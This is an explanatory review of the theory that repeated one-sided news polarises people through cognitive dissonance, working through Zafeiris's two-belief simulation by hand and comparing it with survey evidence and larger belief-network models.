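# Belief polarisation from repeated exposure to news: the cognitive-dissonance mechanism and the evidence for it

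## The claim and the five steps it depends on

Belief polarisation is the splitting of a population into camps with opposed and strongly held attitudes. One proposed cause is repeated exposure to news reports that connect the same two things in the same way. According to this proposal, people who try to keep their beliefs consistent will drift towards extreme attitudes on both things, and different people will drift in opposite directions. The proposal builds on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts.

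Suppose a person likes both a certain politician and a certain vaccine, and the politician comes out against the vaccine. The two attitudes were unrelated before, but now they conflict, and the person feels uncomfortable. Thinking a little less of either the politician or the vaccine would ease the discomfort, and this person thinks less of the politician. The next week the politician attacks the vaccine again, and the person's opinion of the politician falls further, until it turns into dislike. After that, the same reports cause no discomfort, because the person expects a bad politician to attack a good vaccine. Each new report confirms both attitudes and strengthens them. A neighbour who starts with the same two attitudes and follows the same news, but thinks less of the vaccine instead, ends up firmly supporting the politician and firmly opposing the vaccine.

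The example of the politician and the vaccine comes from *Opinion Polarization in Human Communities Can Emerge as a Natural Consequence* (Zafeiris, 2022), which simulates the process. Zafeiris argues that once news starts to circulate, two ordinary human traits are enough to polarise a population: people's beliefs are connected, and people want them to be consistent. People don't have to talk to each other, and the reports don't have to tell the same story each time. Reports of a speech, a leaked email and a vote in parliament all count as repetition if each presents the politician as an opponent of the vaccine. "One-sided news" here means news that keeps linking two things in the same way, always as allies or always as opponents, whether or not it favours a party.

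### Extreme people and polarised populations

An attitude is how far a person is for or against something. In the models, it is a number from -1 (total condemnation) to +1 (total support), with 0 as neutral. Attitude extremity is the distance from 0, so a person at -0.8 is as extreme as a person at +0.8.

A population polarises when its members' attitudes gather at two opposed ends. If ten people all stand at +0.9 on the vaccine, they are extreme but they agree. If five of them move to -0.9, the average extremity stays at 0.9, but the population has polarised. One person can become extreme but cannot polarise, which Zafeiris gives as a reason for simulating whole populations. An experiment that makes every participant more hostile to the same politician has therefore raised extremity while moving the group towards consensus.

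Researchers do not consistently distinguish the two. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion, notes that psychologists count growing extremeness as a form of polarisation, whereas political scientists mostly do not. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues identify nine phenomena called polarisation.

Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side, and it can change without any change in views on issues. The most influential definition, which *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) attributes to Iyengar and colleagues, combines favouritism towards one's own party with animosity towards the other. Affective polarisation and polarisation of views may well reinforce each other. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a sharper division of views around the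 boundary between left and right always raises dislike across that boundary, but dislike can also rise without that particular change.

Whether a study finds polarisation can depend on how it measures it. *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026) describes a simulation in which people in two groups hold opinions about lattes and feelings about one another. It defines opinion polarisation as the gap between the two groups' average opinions of lattes, and affective polarisation as how much more warmly people feel, on average, towards their own group than towards the other. If half of each group loved lattes and the other half hated them, opinion polarisation would be zero, even though people held extreme and opposite opinions. The claim about news predicts two camps, but not whether they will match any existing party or group.

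In the vaccine case, the kinds of polarisation are closely related. The attitude to the vaccine is a view on an issue, and the attitude to the politician is a feeling about a person. Hostility towards the politician's voters would be another kind, but it is not part of the example so far.

### Dissonance and the ways out of it

Leon Festinger, an American social psychologist, set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Researchers still dispute its history and how well its classic experiments replicate. The theory describes relations between cognitions, which are the things a person knows or believes about the world, themselves or their own behaviour, including opinions. Most pairs of cognitions are irrelevant to each other. For example, knowing that a letter takes two weeks to reach Paris by boat has no bearing on whether a dry July is good for corn in Iowa. Two cognitions are consonant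 if one follows from the other, and dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one follows from the other. A farmer who votes Republican but objects to the Republican position on farm prices holds a dissonant pair.

For Festinger, "follows from" could rest on custom and past experience as well as logic, and he admitted that this sometimes made it hard to say in advance whether two cognitions were dissonant. The same difficulty arises with news. If a listener likes both a politician and a vaccine, and the politician gives a speech against the vaccine, whether the speech clashes with the listener's attitudes depends on whether the listener judges politicians by their views on medicine.

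On this theory, dissonance is unpleasant, like hunger, and people act to get rid of it. It grows with the importance of the cognitions and with the share of a person's relevant cognitions that conflict. A belief resists change when plain facts support it, or when changing it would put it in conflict with many other beliefs. When the dissonance between two cognitions exceeds the resistance of the less resistant one, that one changes. So a person whose friends, job and voting record all tie them to the politician should change their view of the vaccine first.

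A person who meets clashing news has three main responses in the list that Zafeiris draws from the psychological literature.

- Reject the information. The person decides that the report is false, and both attitudes stay where they were.
- Revise an attitude. The person thinks less of the politician, or of the vaccine, or of both.
- Add a belief that explains the conflict away. Zafeiris takes an example from the blog of a doctor who had urged relatives to accept a COVID-19 vaccine. The relatives thought well of the doctor and thought the pandemic a hoax. They concluded that the "big players" knew about the hoax and were using ordinary doctors who did not. With that extra belief in place, they could go on trusting the doctor's good intentions and go on refusing the vaccine.

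Festinger's own summary differs a little from Zafeiris's list. It includes changing a cognition, adding new ones, and caring less about the matter. Zafeiris's list omits the last of these, though it seems a likely response to a politician's tenth speech on the same vaccine. Festinger treated rejection mainly as a defence against information people had not chosen to encounter. He expected them to misread it or deny its validity, often before they had fully taken it in. This is awkward for the claim about news, since a person who has dismissed the report has no reason to change either attitude.

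The mechanism has two parts, discomfort and reassurance. Reassurance is the pleasant feeling people get when new information fits what they already believe. Zafeiris gives the example of Paul, who believes that genetically modified food is harmful and then reads the same thing on his favourite blog. He becomes surer of the belief and more attached to the blog. Festinger's theory has no direct equivalent of reassurance. In the theory, consonance is a relation between thoughts, and people with little dissonance have little reason to do anything about their beliefs.

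In Zafeiris's account, discomfort weakens attitudes. The person in the vaccine case likes the politician less and less, which brings that attitude closer to neutral. Reassurance then turns mild dislike into total condemnation. Festinger linked dissonance to extreme opinions in a different way. He suspected that people differ in how much dissonance they can tolerate, and that those who tolerate little would see issues in black and white. A Democrat with a low tolerance, for example, would tend to accept everything the Democrats stood for.

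### Balance among three things

An older theory, set out in *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization* (Heider, 1946), gives a rule for which news fits and which clashes. It considers small patterns of likes, dislikes and associations as one person sees them, for instance among the person, a friend and something the friend made. Some patterns are balanced, as when people like what their friends like, and there is no pressure to change them. In an unbalanced pattern, one of the relations tends to change, and if none can, the person is left with tension.

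Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, put the rule into arithmetic. Write +1 for each positive link and -1 for each negative one, and multiply the signs around the triangle. A product of +1 means balance, and -1 means imbalance. For someone who likes both the politician and the vaccine, the politician's attack gives (+1) × (+1) × (-1) = -1. The same attack has a different meaning for people who start elsewhere:

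| Person's attitude to the politician | Person's attitude to the vaccine | Politician's stance on the vaccine | Product | Triad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | unbalanced |
| -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | balanced |
| +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | balanced |
| -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | unbalanced |

Reversing any one of the three signs repairs an unbalanced triad. Two of the repairs are changes of attitude. The third is to reject the news by deciding that the politician never really opposed the vaccine, perhaps because a journalist twisted their words. Balance theory does not favour one repair over another.

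The last row of the table is less certain than the first. In it, someone who dislikes both the politician and the vaccine hears that the politician dislikes the vaccine too. By the multiplication rule this is as unbalanced as the first row, but Heider was less sure. He left three negative relations out of his definition of balance because he considered the pattern too indeterminate, which is a weaker claim than calling it uncomfortable. The claim about news depends on their being bothered by this, but plenty of people can share a dislike with someone they dislike and think nothing of it.

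The rule also considers only whether each attitude is positive or negative, not how strong it is. A person who mildly dislikes the politician and mildly likes the vaccine is in balance when the politician attacks it, so the rule gives no reason for either attitude to become stronger. Cartwright and Harary knew that liking comes in degrees and treated a model with only positive and negative signs as a first step. To explain why attitudes become more extreme, one also has to assume that news that fits a person's attitudes strengthens the attitudes it connects, even when they are already in balance.

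### The five steps

Put together, these ideas make a chain, and the claim about news needs every link of it.

1. Attitudes have links to one another, and news can create new links. Psychologists and sociologists often draw a person's belief system, meaning the attitudes together with the links between them, as a network whose links are either supportive or contradictory. Believing that germs cause disease supports the belief that contagion comes from the spread of germs, and it tells against the belief that evil spirits cause disease. News enters this picture by joining two points that had no connection, as the first speech did with the politician and the vaccine. Evidence for the step would be an experiment in which a report connects two things, the researchers then change people's attitude to one of them, and the attitude to the other moves as well.

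2. People feel clashing news as discomfort and fitting news as reassurance. Both feelings have to depend on the combination of attitudes, since the same speech should trouble one listener and please another. Researchers could support this by measuring how people feel straight after a report and showing that the feeling follows the fit between the report and both of their attitudes, rather than how gloomy or cheerful the report is.

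3. People respond by changing the attitudes, and do not simply ignore the news. Disbelief, indifference and a convenient extra belief all relieve the discomfort at less cost. What would count in favour of the step is a group of people who accept a clashing report as true and then hold a different attitude to the politician or the vaccine from similar people who never saw it.

4. The changes add up with repetition. This does not follow from the third step. The first speech might do all the work and the tenth none, or attitudes might drift back between one speech and the next. Festinger himself expected a message in the mass media to raise doubts more often than to reverse an opinion, and thought that talking to chosen acquaintances would often remove the doubts again. A study would have to show attitudes that keep moving in the same direction as further reports arrive, and that stay moved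 when the reports stop.

5. People who start on different sides end at opposite extremes. Only here does the claim concern a population. If everyone settled the conflict in the same way, say by dropping the politician, the first four steps could all hold and the outcome would be an extreme consensus. The evidence to look for is a mixed population that receives the same one-sided news and afterwards gathers at two opposed ends, while a similar population without that news does not.

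## The two-belief model: how one-sided news produces extreme attitudes

Zafeiris's model is small enough to work through by hand. Each simulated person, or agent, has an attitude to the politician (a1) and an attitude to the vaccine (a2). Each report presents the politician and the vaccine as either allies (K = +1) or opponents (K = -1). The program picks an agent at random, gives it the report and adjusts its attitudes, then repeats this many thousands of times. Agents never communicate with one another.

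### The rules

The program first works out how well the report fits what the agent already thinks:

C = a1 × a2 × K

A positive C is reassurance and a negative C is dissonance. C follows the multiplication rule of balance theory but also includes the strength of the attitudes. If someone whose attitude is 0.6 towards the politician and 0.5 towards the vaccine hears that the politician has attacked the vaccine, C = 0.6 × 0.5 × (-1) = -0.30. For someone whose attitude is 0.1 towards both, C is -0.01, which is almost no dissonance.

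The program then adds C to the size of each attitude, meaning its distance from zero, and keeps the sign:

new attitude = sign of old attitude × (size of old attitude + ρ × C) + noise

Reassurance therefore pushes both attitudes towards the extremes, whether for or against, and dissonance pulls both towards neutral. The noise is a random number, between -0.01 and +0.01 in the main simulations, and stands for everything else that might shift an attitude. If the result goes past +1 or -1, the program sets the attitude to that limit.

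The parameter ρ (rho) controls how much of C takes effect. Zafeiris first defines it as a random number between 0 and 1, then gives its value as 1 for the main results. In the supplement, however, the main results use the random number. The public code, *Opinion polarization in human communities as a consequence of beliefs being interconnected* (Computational Model Library, 2022), may not settle the matter, because it was released six months before Zafeiris submitted the paper. The discrepancy should affect how fast attitudes change more than where they end up. A random ρ averages 0.5, so a typical report would move attitudes half as far as when ρ is 1.

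The last rule makes strong attitudes hard to shift. The chance that a report changes an attitude is 1 - |a|, where |a| is the attitude's size. An attitude of size 0.6 has a 40% chance of changing. A neutral attitude always changes, and an attitude at +1 or -1 never does.

### From liking both to condemning one

The worked examples in this section were calculated for this report from Zafeiris's equations. In all of them, ρ is 1. Unless stated otherwise, there is no noise and every update happens. The person in the table starts at 0.6 on the politician and 0.5 on the vaccine.

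| Reports heard | Politician supports the vaccine (K = +1) | Politician attacks the vaccine (K = -1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.60 and 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.30 and 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.24 and 0.14 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 0.21 and 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 and 1 | 0.13 and 0.03 |

Two friendly news reports turn a moderate supporter of both into a total supporter. The first report gives C = 0.30 and the second gives C = 0.72, which would raise the attitudes to 1.62 and 1.52, but the program caps them at 1.

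Repeated clashing news has less effect each time, because C depends on the attitudes and shrinks with them. The first attack lowers each attitude by 0.30, the second by 0.06 and the third by about 0.03. Both attitudes fall by the same amount each time, so the gap between them stays at 0.1, and they approach 0.1 and 0 without reaching them.

Dissonance alone can't turn liking into dislike in this model. After a clashing report, the new size of the first attitude is |a1| - |a1| × |a2|, or |a1| × (1 - |a2|). Neither factor can be negative, so the attitude can shrink to zero but can't change sign. In the story of the person whose esteem for the politician gradually turns into hatred, it is noise that moves the attitude past zero in the model.

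Suppose the person's attitude to the vaccine has fallen to 0.005 while their attitude to the politician is 0.1, and a random nudge of -0.01 takes the vaccine attitude to -0.005. The person now slightly likes the politician and slightly dislikes the vaccine. The next attack on the vaccine fits these attitudes, so C turns positive and reassurance takes over. Without further noise, the vaccine attitude needs another 35 reports to reach -1, or total condemnation, and most of the movement comes at the end. It is only -0.04 after 20 reports and -0.28 after 31, then reaches -1 in four more. An observer would see the person stay indifferent for a long time and then suddenly turn against the vaccine.

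So the weaker of the two attitudes tends to flip. This person keeps the politician and turns against the vaccine, whereas a neighbour who started at 0.5 and 0.6 would more likely do the reverse. Researchers could test that on individuals by measuring both attitudes before the news begins. (Congruity theory, a psychological account from the 1950s, also expects the weaker attitude to give way more.)

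This is only a tendency, because whether each attitude changes is a matter of chance. At 0.6 and 0.5, if the program draws separately for each attitude, the first report has a 20% chance of changing the attitude to the politician but not the other. The attitude to the politician then falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and becomes the weaker of the two. A person at 0.9 and 0.2 is much more predictable. The first clashing report to move the weaker attitude would usually take it from 0.2 to about 0.02, where noise can easily push it below zero.

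### What happens to a population

In most of the simulations, Zafeiris started with attitudes spread evenly between -1 and +1. Only one agent hears the news at each step, so the average number of reports per agent is the number of steps divided by the number of agents.

| Agents | Steps | Reports per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | Neutral attitudes are common |
| 100 | 3,000 | 30 | Neutral attitudes are still common, but a considerable share are extreme |
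| 1,000 | 150,000 | 150 | Neutrality has given way to the two extremes |
| 100 | 50,000 | 500 | The vast majority are at the two extremes |

When the news presents the politician and the vaccine as opponents, about half the agents end up fully supporting the politician and fully condemning the vaccine, and about half do the opposite. When the news presents them as allies, one camp supports both and the other condemns both. In 200 runs with 100 agents, the differences between runs shrank as the news continued, so the outcome does not depend on the particular starting attitudes. Two camps still formed with noise as high as 0.5, fifty times its usual level, and the only change was that neutral attitudes disappeared sooner.

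The model therefore predicts that, as exposure grows, people whose attitudes clash with the news should first become more neutral and only later more extreme. The hand calculation is consistent with this, since ten clashing reports leave the example person at 0.13 and 0.03. Zafeiris did not study limited exposure extensively, but the prediction makes the model harder to test, because an experiment that found people more moderate after five or ten reports would not count against it.

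Half the agents never go through that neutral stage. In an evenly spread population, a quarter like both things, a quarter dislike both, and half like one and dislike the other. If the news presents the two as opponents, it is consistent with the attitudes of that last half from the first report, so reassurance moves them to the extreme on whichever side they already favoured. Much of the polarisation in the main simulations therefore does not require dissonance.

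The model is weaker for the quarter of agents who dislike both the politician and the vaccine. When the politician attacks the vaccine, an agent with attitudes of -0.6 and -0.5 gets C = -0.30 and moves to -0.3 and -0.2. The agent now dislikes both less because one attacked the other. Heider was unsure about this pattern, and if people who dislike both feel no discomfort, a quarter of the population has no reason to change their attitudes.

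In a more telling simulation, Zafeiris started all 1,000 agents at exactly zero on both attitudes. After 300,000 steps, or 300 reports each, they had split into the same two camps. The agents were identical and heard the same news, so only noise could have determined who joined which camp, and it is impossible to predict where any one of them will end up. The fifth step of the claim concerns people who start on different sides, but the model doesn't require that. Two less drastic starting points, with attitudes bunched loosely or tightly around zero, led to the same result, though the tighter bunching took longer.

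These results are not yet evidence about people. The equations assume the first four steps of the claim, and they don't let attitudes fade back between reports. Only the fifth step, the split into two camps, is a result of the model. One of the journal's reviewers asked Zafeiris how anyone could tell that the model was good without data on its outcomes. The numbers of reports are open to the same question, because the size of the change that one report causes was not based on measurement. With ρ at 0.01, the model would need far more than 150 reports to produce the same effect. The model predicts the order of events, but its figures of 10 and 150 reports are not forecasts for a real news audience.

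### Adding a belief that explains the conflict away

Zafeiris also simulated people who deal with dissonance by adopting a new belief. Suppose someone who likes the politician hears a suggestion that drug companies are paying journalists to make the politician look bad. The person's attitude to this suggestion is a3, and the link between the suggestion and the politician, K_NB, is again +1 or -1. The chance of adopting the belief is a1 × a3 × K_NB if that product is positive, and zero otherwise. If a1 is 0.6, a3 is 0.5 and the link is supportive (+1), the chance is 30%. If the person finds the suggestion distasteful, so that a3 is -0.5, the chance is zero.

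After 150 reports each, most of the 1,000 agents in this version were still extreme about the original two things, though a small group had stayed neutral. Agents who had adopted the new belief tended to be extreme about that as well, and the rest kept their initial attitude to it.

The simulation does not quite match the story that inspired it. The doctor's relatives adopted the theory about "big players" and could then leave their old attitudes alone. In the simulation, the new belief becomes extreme along with the other two, and the pressure on the original attitudes continues as before. The formula for adopting the new belief also has no term for the original conflict, so a comfortable person is as likely to adopt the theory as a distressed one. The simulation shows that an extra belief can become extreme too, but not whether an explanation that removed the conflict would keep people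 moderate. The third step of the claim implies that it would, because they would have nothing left to resolve.

### News that does not always point the same way

K stays constant throughout every run that Zafeiris reports, so the news is always one-sided. Zafeiris accepts that real communities hear many kinds of news with different messages. *Opinion polarisation in social networks driven by cognitive dissonance avoidance* (Kovács, Zafeiris and Palla, 2024) describes a later network version in which the links between ideas shift as agents talk, but the two-belief model does not include this variation.

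A hand calculation suggests that mixed news makes attitudes more moderate. Suppose the person at 0.6 and 0.5 receives one report of each kind and, as before, every update happens. If the friendly report comes first, the attitudes rise to 0.9 and 0.8. The attack then gives C = -0.72, and they drop to 0.18 and 0.08. If the attack comes first, they fall to 0.3 and 0.2, and the friendly report raises them only to 0.36 and 0.26. The person ends up more moderate in either order because fitting news enlarges the attitudes, which makes the next clash more painful, while clashing news shrinks them, so the next fitting report raises them less. The same holds for any pair of nonzero attitudes.

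An agent at the limit of +1 on both beliefs who heard one attack and updated would drop to 0 on both.

The rule about the chance of change prevents this. At +1 the chance is zero, so that agent stays put. At 0.9 and 0.8 the chances are 10% and 20%, and if the program draws separately for each attitude, there is a 72% probability that the attack changes nothing. At 0.6 and 0.5 that probability is 30%. Agents that fitting news has already pushed towards an extreme are therefore likely to ignore the news that would bring them back. A run of fitting reports will occasionally carry an agent all the way to an extreme, and no agent returns from there, so over a long enough time even evenly mixed news should leave more and more agents stuck at the extremes. Zafeiris reports no simulation runs that would show how quickly this happens.

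Other modellers report a similar result in *How opinions get more extreme in an age of information abundance* (2023): even the most balanced supply of information can drive people to extreme attitudes through gradual random drift if they consult a lot of it. One of the paper's two models predicts this drift even when every item is moderate. So in Zafeiris's model, whether balanced news makes people more moderate or slowly polarises them depends on whether strong attitudes really stop changing.

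### Do extreme attitudes freeze?

In Klein and Stavrova (2023), *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys*, 283 participants judged imaginary people with extreme opinions less likely to change their minds than those with moderate ones. Surveys that followed real people found mostly the opposite. In the United States, 4,668 people answered the same questions up to three times, two years apart. On five of eight issues, those who began at the ends of the scale changed more than those in the middle. Two other issues showed no clear pattern, and on gay and lesbian rights, people at the ends changed less. In the Netherlands, where 11,570 people answered up to 13 yearly surveys, people at the ends changed more on nine of ten issues; the exception was euthanasia. When people at the ends did change, they generally moved towards the middle.

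Some of that movement may be random error in people's answers. A person whose real attitude is 0.8 may tick the top box on one occasion and the next box down two years later, and so seem to have become less extreme. Klein and Stavrova checked for this by comparing issues, and found that attitudes changed together on related issues but not on unrelated ones. They argue that random error would have affected all issues alike. Their check helps, but it would not detect a passing mood that affected several related answers on the same day.

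Evidence from shorter periods supports the opposite conclusion. *Persistent beliefs* includes a study that measured the left-right position of 5,812 people three times during a referendum and found that those at the political extremes shifted less than moderates. Klein and Stavrova suspect the results differ because earlier work covered weeks and theirs covered years. Zafeiris's model counts reports, not time, so a referendum campaign and a decade of occasional headlines are equivalent if they contain the same number of reports. The freezing rule looks more plausible for the campaign than for the decade.

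A third kind of test measures how people respond to evidence. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them and rated them again. Both liberals and conservatives raised their ratings, by 13 to 20 points on average. People further from the political centre moved slightly less. One standard deviation of extra extremity, roughly the typical distance of a person from the average, reduced the movement by at most 1.5 points. The study measured how extreme people's general politics were, not how extreme their views on each statement were, so the comparison with the model is loose. Still, the model makes someone at 0.9 a quarter as likely to change as someone at 0.6, and the study found no drop that steep.

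Total freezing therefore looks wrong, though some extra resistance over short periods may be real. The main result doesn't require total freezing. Zafeiris tried an alternative in which strong attitudes move by smaller amounts. In its mildest form, an attitude of 0.5 could change at most about two-thirds as much as a neutral one, and an attitude of 0.75 about two-fifths as much. The two camps still appeared under one-sided news. This makes sense, because once an agent's attitudes fit the news, every further report pushes them towards the extremes and only noise pushes them back. Under mixed news, the lack of a way back from the extremes would change the outcome.

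### Do neutral people stay neutral?

Under the same rule, neutral attitudes are the easiest to change. The reviewer who asked Zafeiris about validation doubted this too, since in their experience people with no opinion on a subject mostly remain uninterested in it. The reviewer suggested treating a neutral attitude, or zero, as another position that is hard to leave.

Some people are neutral on purpose. Vaughan-Johnston, Fowlie and colleagues (2025), in *The Preference for Attitude Neutrality*, studied 1,873 people and found that some regard neutral attitudes as better and truer than other attitudes. These people tended to be neutral about things in general and to place themselves in the political centre. They also responded with bias to messages that the researchers had arbitrarily labelled "moderate". In the simulation, small random nudges eventually drive everyone out of the middle, but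 an agent of this kind would resist them. If there were many such agents, the population would not polarise in the way the model predicts.

The formula has a stranger consequence for people who are neutral about just one of the two things. Suppose someone strongly supports the vaccine, at 0.8, and has never heard of the politician, who attacks it. In the model, C = 0 × 0.8 × (-1) = 0, so the report has no effect, although common sense suggests that this person will dislike the politician at once. The dislike can only begin when noise happens to push the attitude to the politician below zero. From -0.005, it would nearly double with each report and reach total condemnation in about nine. The model gets to the expected result, but it leaves out the direct way in which people form a first impression of someone from what that person supports or opposes.

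### Who is reporting, and who believes it

Zafeiris assumes that the source of a report does not matter. The equations treat gossip from a friend, a state broadcast and a post by a stranger in the same way, so one simple model can cover them all. The example of Paul and genetically modified food shows the difficulty with this assumption. Paul trusts the blog, and his attitude towards it is one of the two attitudes in the example. If a newspaper he despises had carried the same claim, he might have ignored it or believed the reverse. To represent that, the model would need a third attitude, towards the newspaper, and another link.

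A distrusted source also makes it easy to reject the news altogether. Zafeiris lists rejection among the common responses to dissonance but leaves it out of the simulations. If agents rejected every clashing report and accepted every fitting one, half of an evenly spread population would not move. The other half would still go to the two extremes, through reassurance alone. If agents rejected nine clashing reports in ten, the first half would follow the usual path at about a tenth of the speed.

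It seems more likely that people reject the reports that cause them the most discomfort. Someone at 0.9 on both the politician and the vaccine has good reason to decide that the attack never happened, whereas someone at 0.1 on both can believe it with little discomfort. In that case, some people would continue to strongly support both, however often the news reported a conflict between them. In Zafeiris's simulation, hardly anyone still strongly supports both after long exposure. If researchers found many such people in a heavily exposed audience, the model without rejection would be wrong about them.

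## Simulations with larger belief systems and social contact

Agents in Zafeiris's model have only two attitudes and never talk to one another. People hold many connected beliefs and often hear news in conversation, so several research groups have built larger models. Most of these can also produce polarisation, but their results differ on what happens when agents are more averse to inconsistency. In one, most agents become moderate if their aversion to dissonance is strong enough.

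### A hundred copies of the same person

Kovács and colleagues started each simulation with 100 identical agents. Every agent had an attitude to each of ten concepts, which could stand for politicians, policies or football teams. The attitude to one concept stayed at +1 and the attitude to another at -1 throughout, to represent things nearly everyone loves or hates, such as mothers and death. Each agent also had an association for each pair of concepts, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly it connected the two. At the start, every agent was willing to talk to every other.

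The program then repeats the same kind of conversation many times.

1. It picks a speaker at random. The speaker picks a listener, favouring people with whom it has strong ties and friends of those people.
2. The speaker raises a pair of concepts, favouring pairs that it associates strongly.
3. The listener's association between the two concepts grows by a random amount. The program then scales all the listener's associations so that their total stays the same.
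4. The listener tries out 30 random changes of attitude, one at a time, and mostly keeps those that make its beliefs more coherent.
5. The tie between the two agents strengthens if they agree about the concepts and weakens if they disagree. A tie that falls to zero disappears.

The coherence of a pair of concepts is the product of the two attitudes and the association between them. For example, a fan who loves a football team and hates match-fixing feels no clash until a scandal connects the two. The program multiplies every clash by a dissonance penalty, d. At d = 4, a clash counts four times as much as an equally strong match.

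Associations in this model are never negative, so agents can learn only that two things are connected, whereas the reports in Zafeiris's two-belief model present them as allies or as opponents. To represent a politician's attack on a vaccine, this model would need a separate concept such as "refusing the vaccine". It also has no news source, so any repetition comes from what an agent's friends keep talking about.

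Even identical agents drift apart under these rules. Strengthening one association weakens the others, which can make a listener's beliefs less coherent and prompt a change of attitude. Since chance decides the topics and the changes on offer, different agents change in different ways. When agents talked freely to friends of friends, the outcome depended on d:

| Dissonance penalty | Typical outcome |
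|---|---|
| 2 | Consensus: one group with similar attitudes |
| 4 | Two camps with different attitudes and fewer ties between them |
| About 6 and above | A large group that is neutral on almost everything, usually with a few extremists on both sides |

The consensus broke down quite suddenly at around d = 3. When agents kept more to their own friends, the population split into more groups, and under the strictest rule it split into isolated groups of two to six agents.

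Attitudes became steadily less extreme on average as d rose, so the consensus at d = 2 was the most extreme of the three outcomes, and the two camps at d = 4 were milder on average. This fits poorly with the simple claim that discomfort with conflicting beliefs drives people to extremes.

The coherence formula shows why extremity falls. Suppose an agent associates a new concept with the universally loved one at 0.5 and with the universally hated one at 0.1. If its attitude to the new concept is a positive number x, the match with the loved concept adds 0.5x to its coherence and the clash with the hated one subtracts 0.1 × d × x.

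- At d = 2 the total is 0.3x, so the agent does best by moving to +1.
- At d = 4 the total is 0.1x. Moving to +1 is still best, but the agent gains much less from it.
- At d = 6 the total is -0.1x, so any liking for the concept makes things worse. Disliking it would be worse still, because that would clash with the stronger association. The best attitude is 0.

The switch to neutrality at d = 5 depends on the numbers used here, and a concept with more evenly mixed associations would turn neutral at a lower d. As in the two-belief model, reassurance makes attitudes more extreme and dissonance moderates them. Kovács and colleagues found that at moderate values of d, agents usually stayed neutral only temporarily before returning to an extreme, sometimes the opposite one. So dissonance contributes to polarisation in this model mainly by letting agents change sides.

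### Conflict within a person and between friends

In *Networks of Beliefs*, Dalege, Galesic and Olsson (2024) distinguish three kinds of dissonance. Personal dissonance is conflict among a person's own beliefs, such as thinking that vaccines work but are dangerous. Social dissonance is a gap between what people believe and what they think their friends believe. External dissonance is a gap between what people think their friends believe and what those friends actually believe. A conflict causes discomfort only if the person pays attention to it, and the model has a separate attention parameter for each kind of dissonance.

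Attention determines how reliably people reduce dissonance. Suppose one change of belief would lower a person's dissonance by one unit and another would raise it by one unit. With attention at 0.5, the theory's low setting, the person is about 1.6 times as likely to make the change that lowers dissonance. At the high setting of 2, they are about 7.4 times as likely.

In simulations of people with ten connected beliefs each, low attention to personal dissonance left most people near neutral, and high attention sent them to one extreme or the other. Dalege and colleagues then simulated a society of 100 people in two clusters of 50. Any two people had a 40% chance of a tie if they belonged to the same cluster and a 1% chance if they did not. The results depended on where people directed their attention:

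- With little attention to personal and social dissonance, people settled on a moderate consensus.
- With little attention to personal dissonance but a lot to the social and external kinds, they ended in either an extreme consensus or two opposed clusters.
- With a lot of attention to personal dissonance, individuals tended to become extreme whatever their friends thought, so each cluster contained people from both ends.

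A stronger concern for consistency therefore makes people more extreme here and less extreme in the model of Kovács and colleagues. This is because attention magnifies both matches and clashes, whereas d magnifies only clashes. A person who enjoys beliefs that fit together and a person who hates beliefs that clash might both say they care about consistency, but they move in different directions in the models. The claim about news does not specify which kind of person it applies to.

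Both models also assume that extreme beliefs are more coherent than mild ones. If two beliefs support each other, attitudes of 0.3 and 0.3 give a product of 0.09, and attitudes of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.81. A rule based on the distance between the attitudes would treat the two pairs as equally consistent. Dalege and colleagues defend the product by arguing that an extreme belief is less ambiguous. They also tried several other rules, and only the product reproduced the two-peaked pattern in their survey data. That result is a reason to use the product, but the push towards extremes still comes partly from the choice of formula and not just from the desire for consistency.

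Their theory allows for news as an outside influence on a belief, but they set that influence to zero in the polarisation runs. The simulations model people reorganising their beliefs and reacting to friends, without repeated news reports.

Unlike most work of this kind, the theory comes with new data. In one survey, 973 Americans answered questions about genetically modified food, their related moral and political beliefs, and the views of five people they knew. Discomfort about conflict among their own beliefs and discomfort about disagreement with friends were related but distinct. People who said that consistency mattered to them more often held extreme beliefs about the food, whether for or against it. They also changed their beliefs less after the researchers gave them information about the food's safety.

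A second survey asked 669 Americans about genetically modified food, flu vaccination and climate change, and asked friends they nominated what they actually believed. Participants had slightly more extreme beliefs if they thought it was important to know what their friends believed, or if they discussed the topic with those friends more often. The evidence for external dissonance was weaker, since differences between a friend's actual views and what the participant thought they were did not reliably predict discomfort.

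These surveys measured whether people who value consistency hold more extreme opinions, but didn't test whether valuing consistency made their opinions extreme. Someone with a strong opinion about genetically modified food may come to care about consistency because of that opinion. The result on information could also count for or against the claim about news. If the people who most dislike inconsistency are the hardest to persuade, they may be rejecting information that conflicts with their beliefs. However, participants had only one lesson on food safety, and repeated exposure to headlines over months might weaken that resistance.

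### Belief systems taken from surveys

Batzke, Steiglechner and colleagues (2025), in *From cognitive coherence to political polarization*, based their simulated agents on which beliefs real people hold together. They used the European Social Survey, which regularly questions people across Europe about politics and values, and grouped respondents by which of their answers tended to go together. Two people with opposite views can belong to the same group if their views on immigration and taxes are linked in the same way.

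In the published code, *Belief dynamics with coherence-seeking agents* (2024), an agent occasionally considers a new belief, either through random reflection or by borrowing from a neighbour. The agent is more likely to adopt a belief that fits the pattern for its group. Agents polarised when they strongly favoured coherence, especially when the groups had different patterns. A new belief could then fit well for one neighbour and badly for another. Zafeiris's agents, by contrast, all link the politician and the vaccine in the same way.

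Burattini Freire, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *SimPol*, extended this approach to 23 countries. They used the answers of 37,118 people in the survey's 2016 round to estimate a network of 20 political beliefs for each country. People's left-right position was a fairly consistent guide to their other views in Western Europe, but a poorer one in Eastern Europe.

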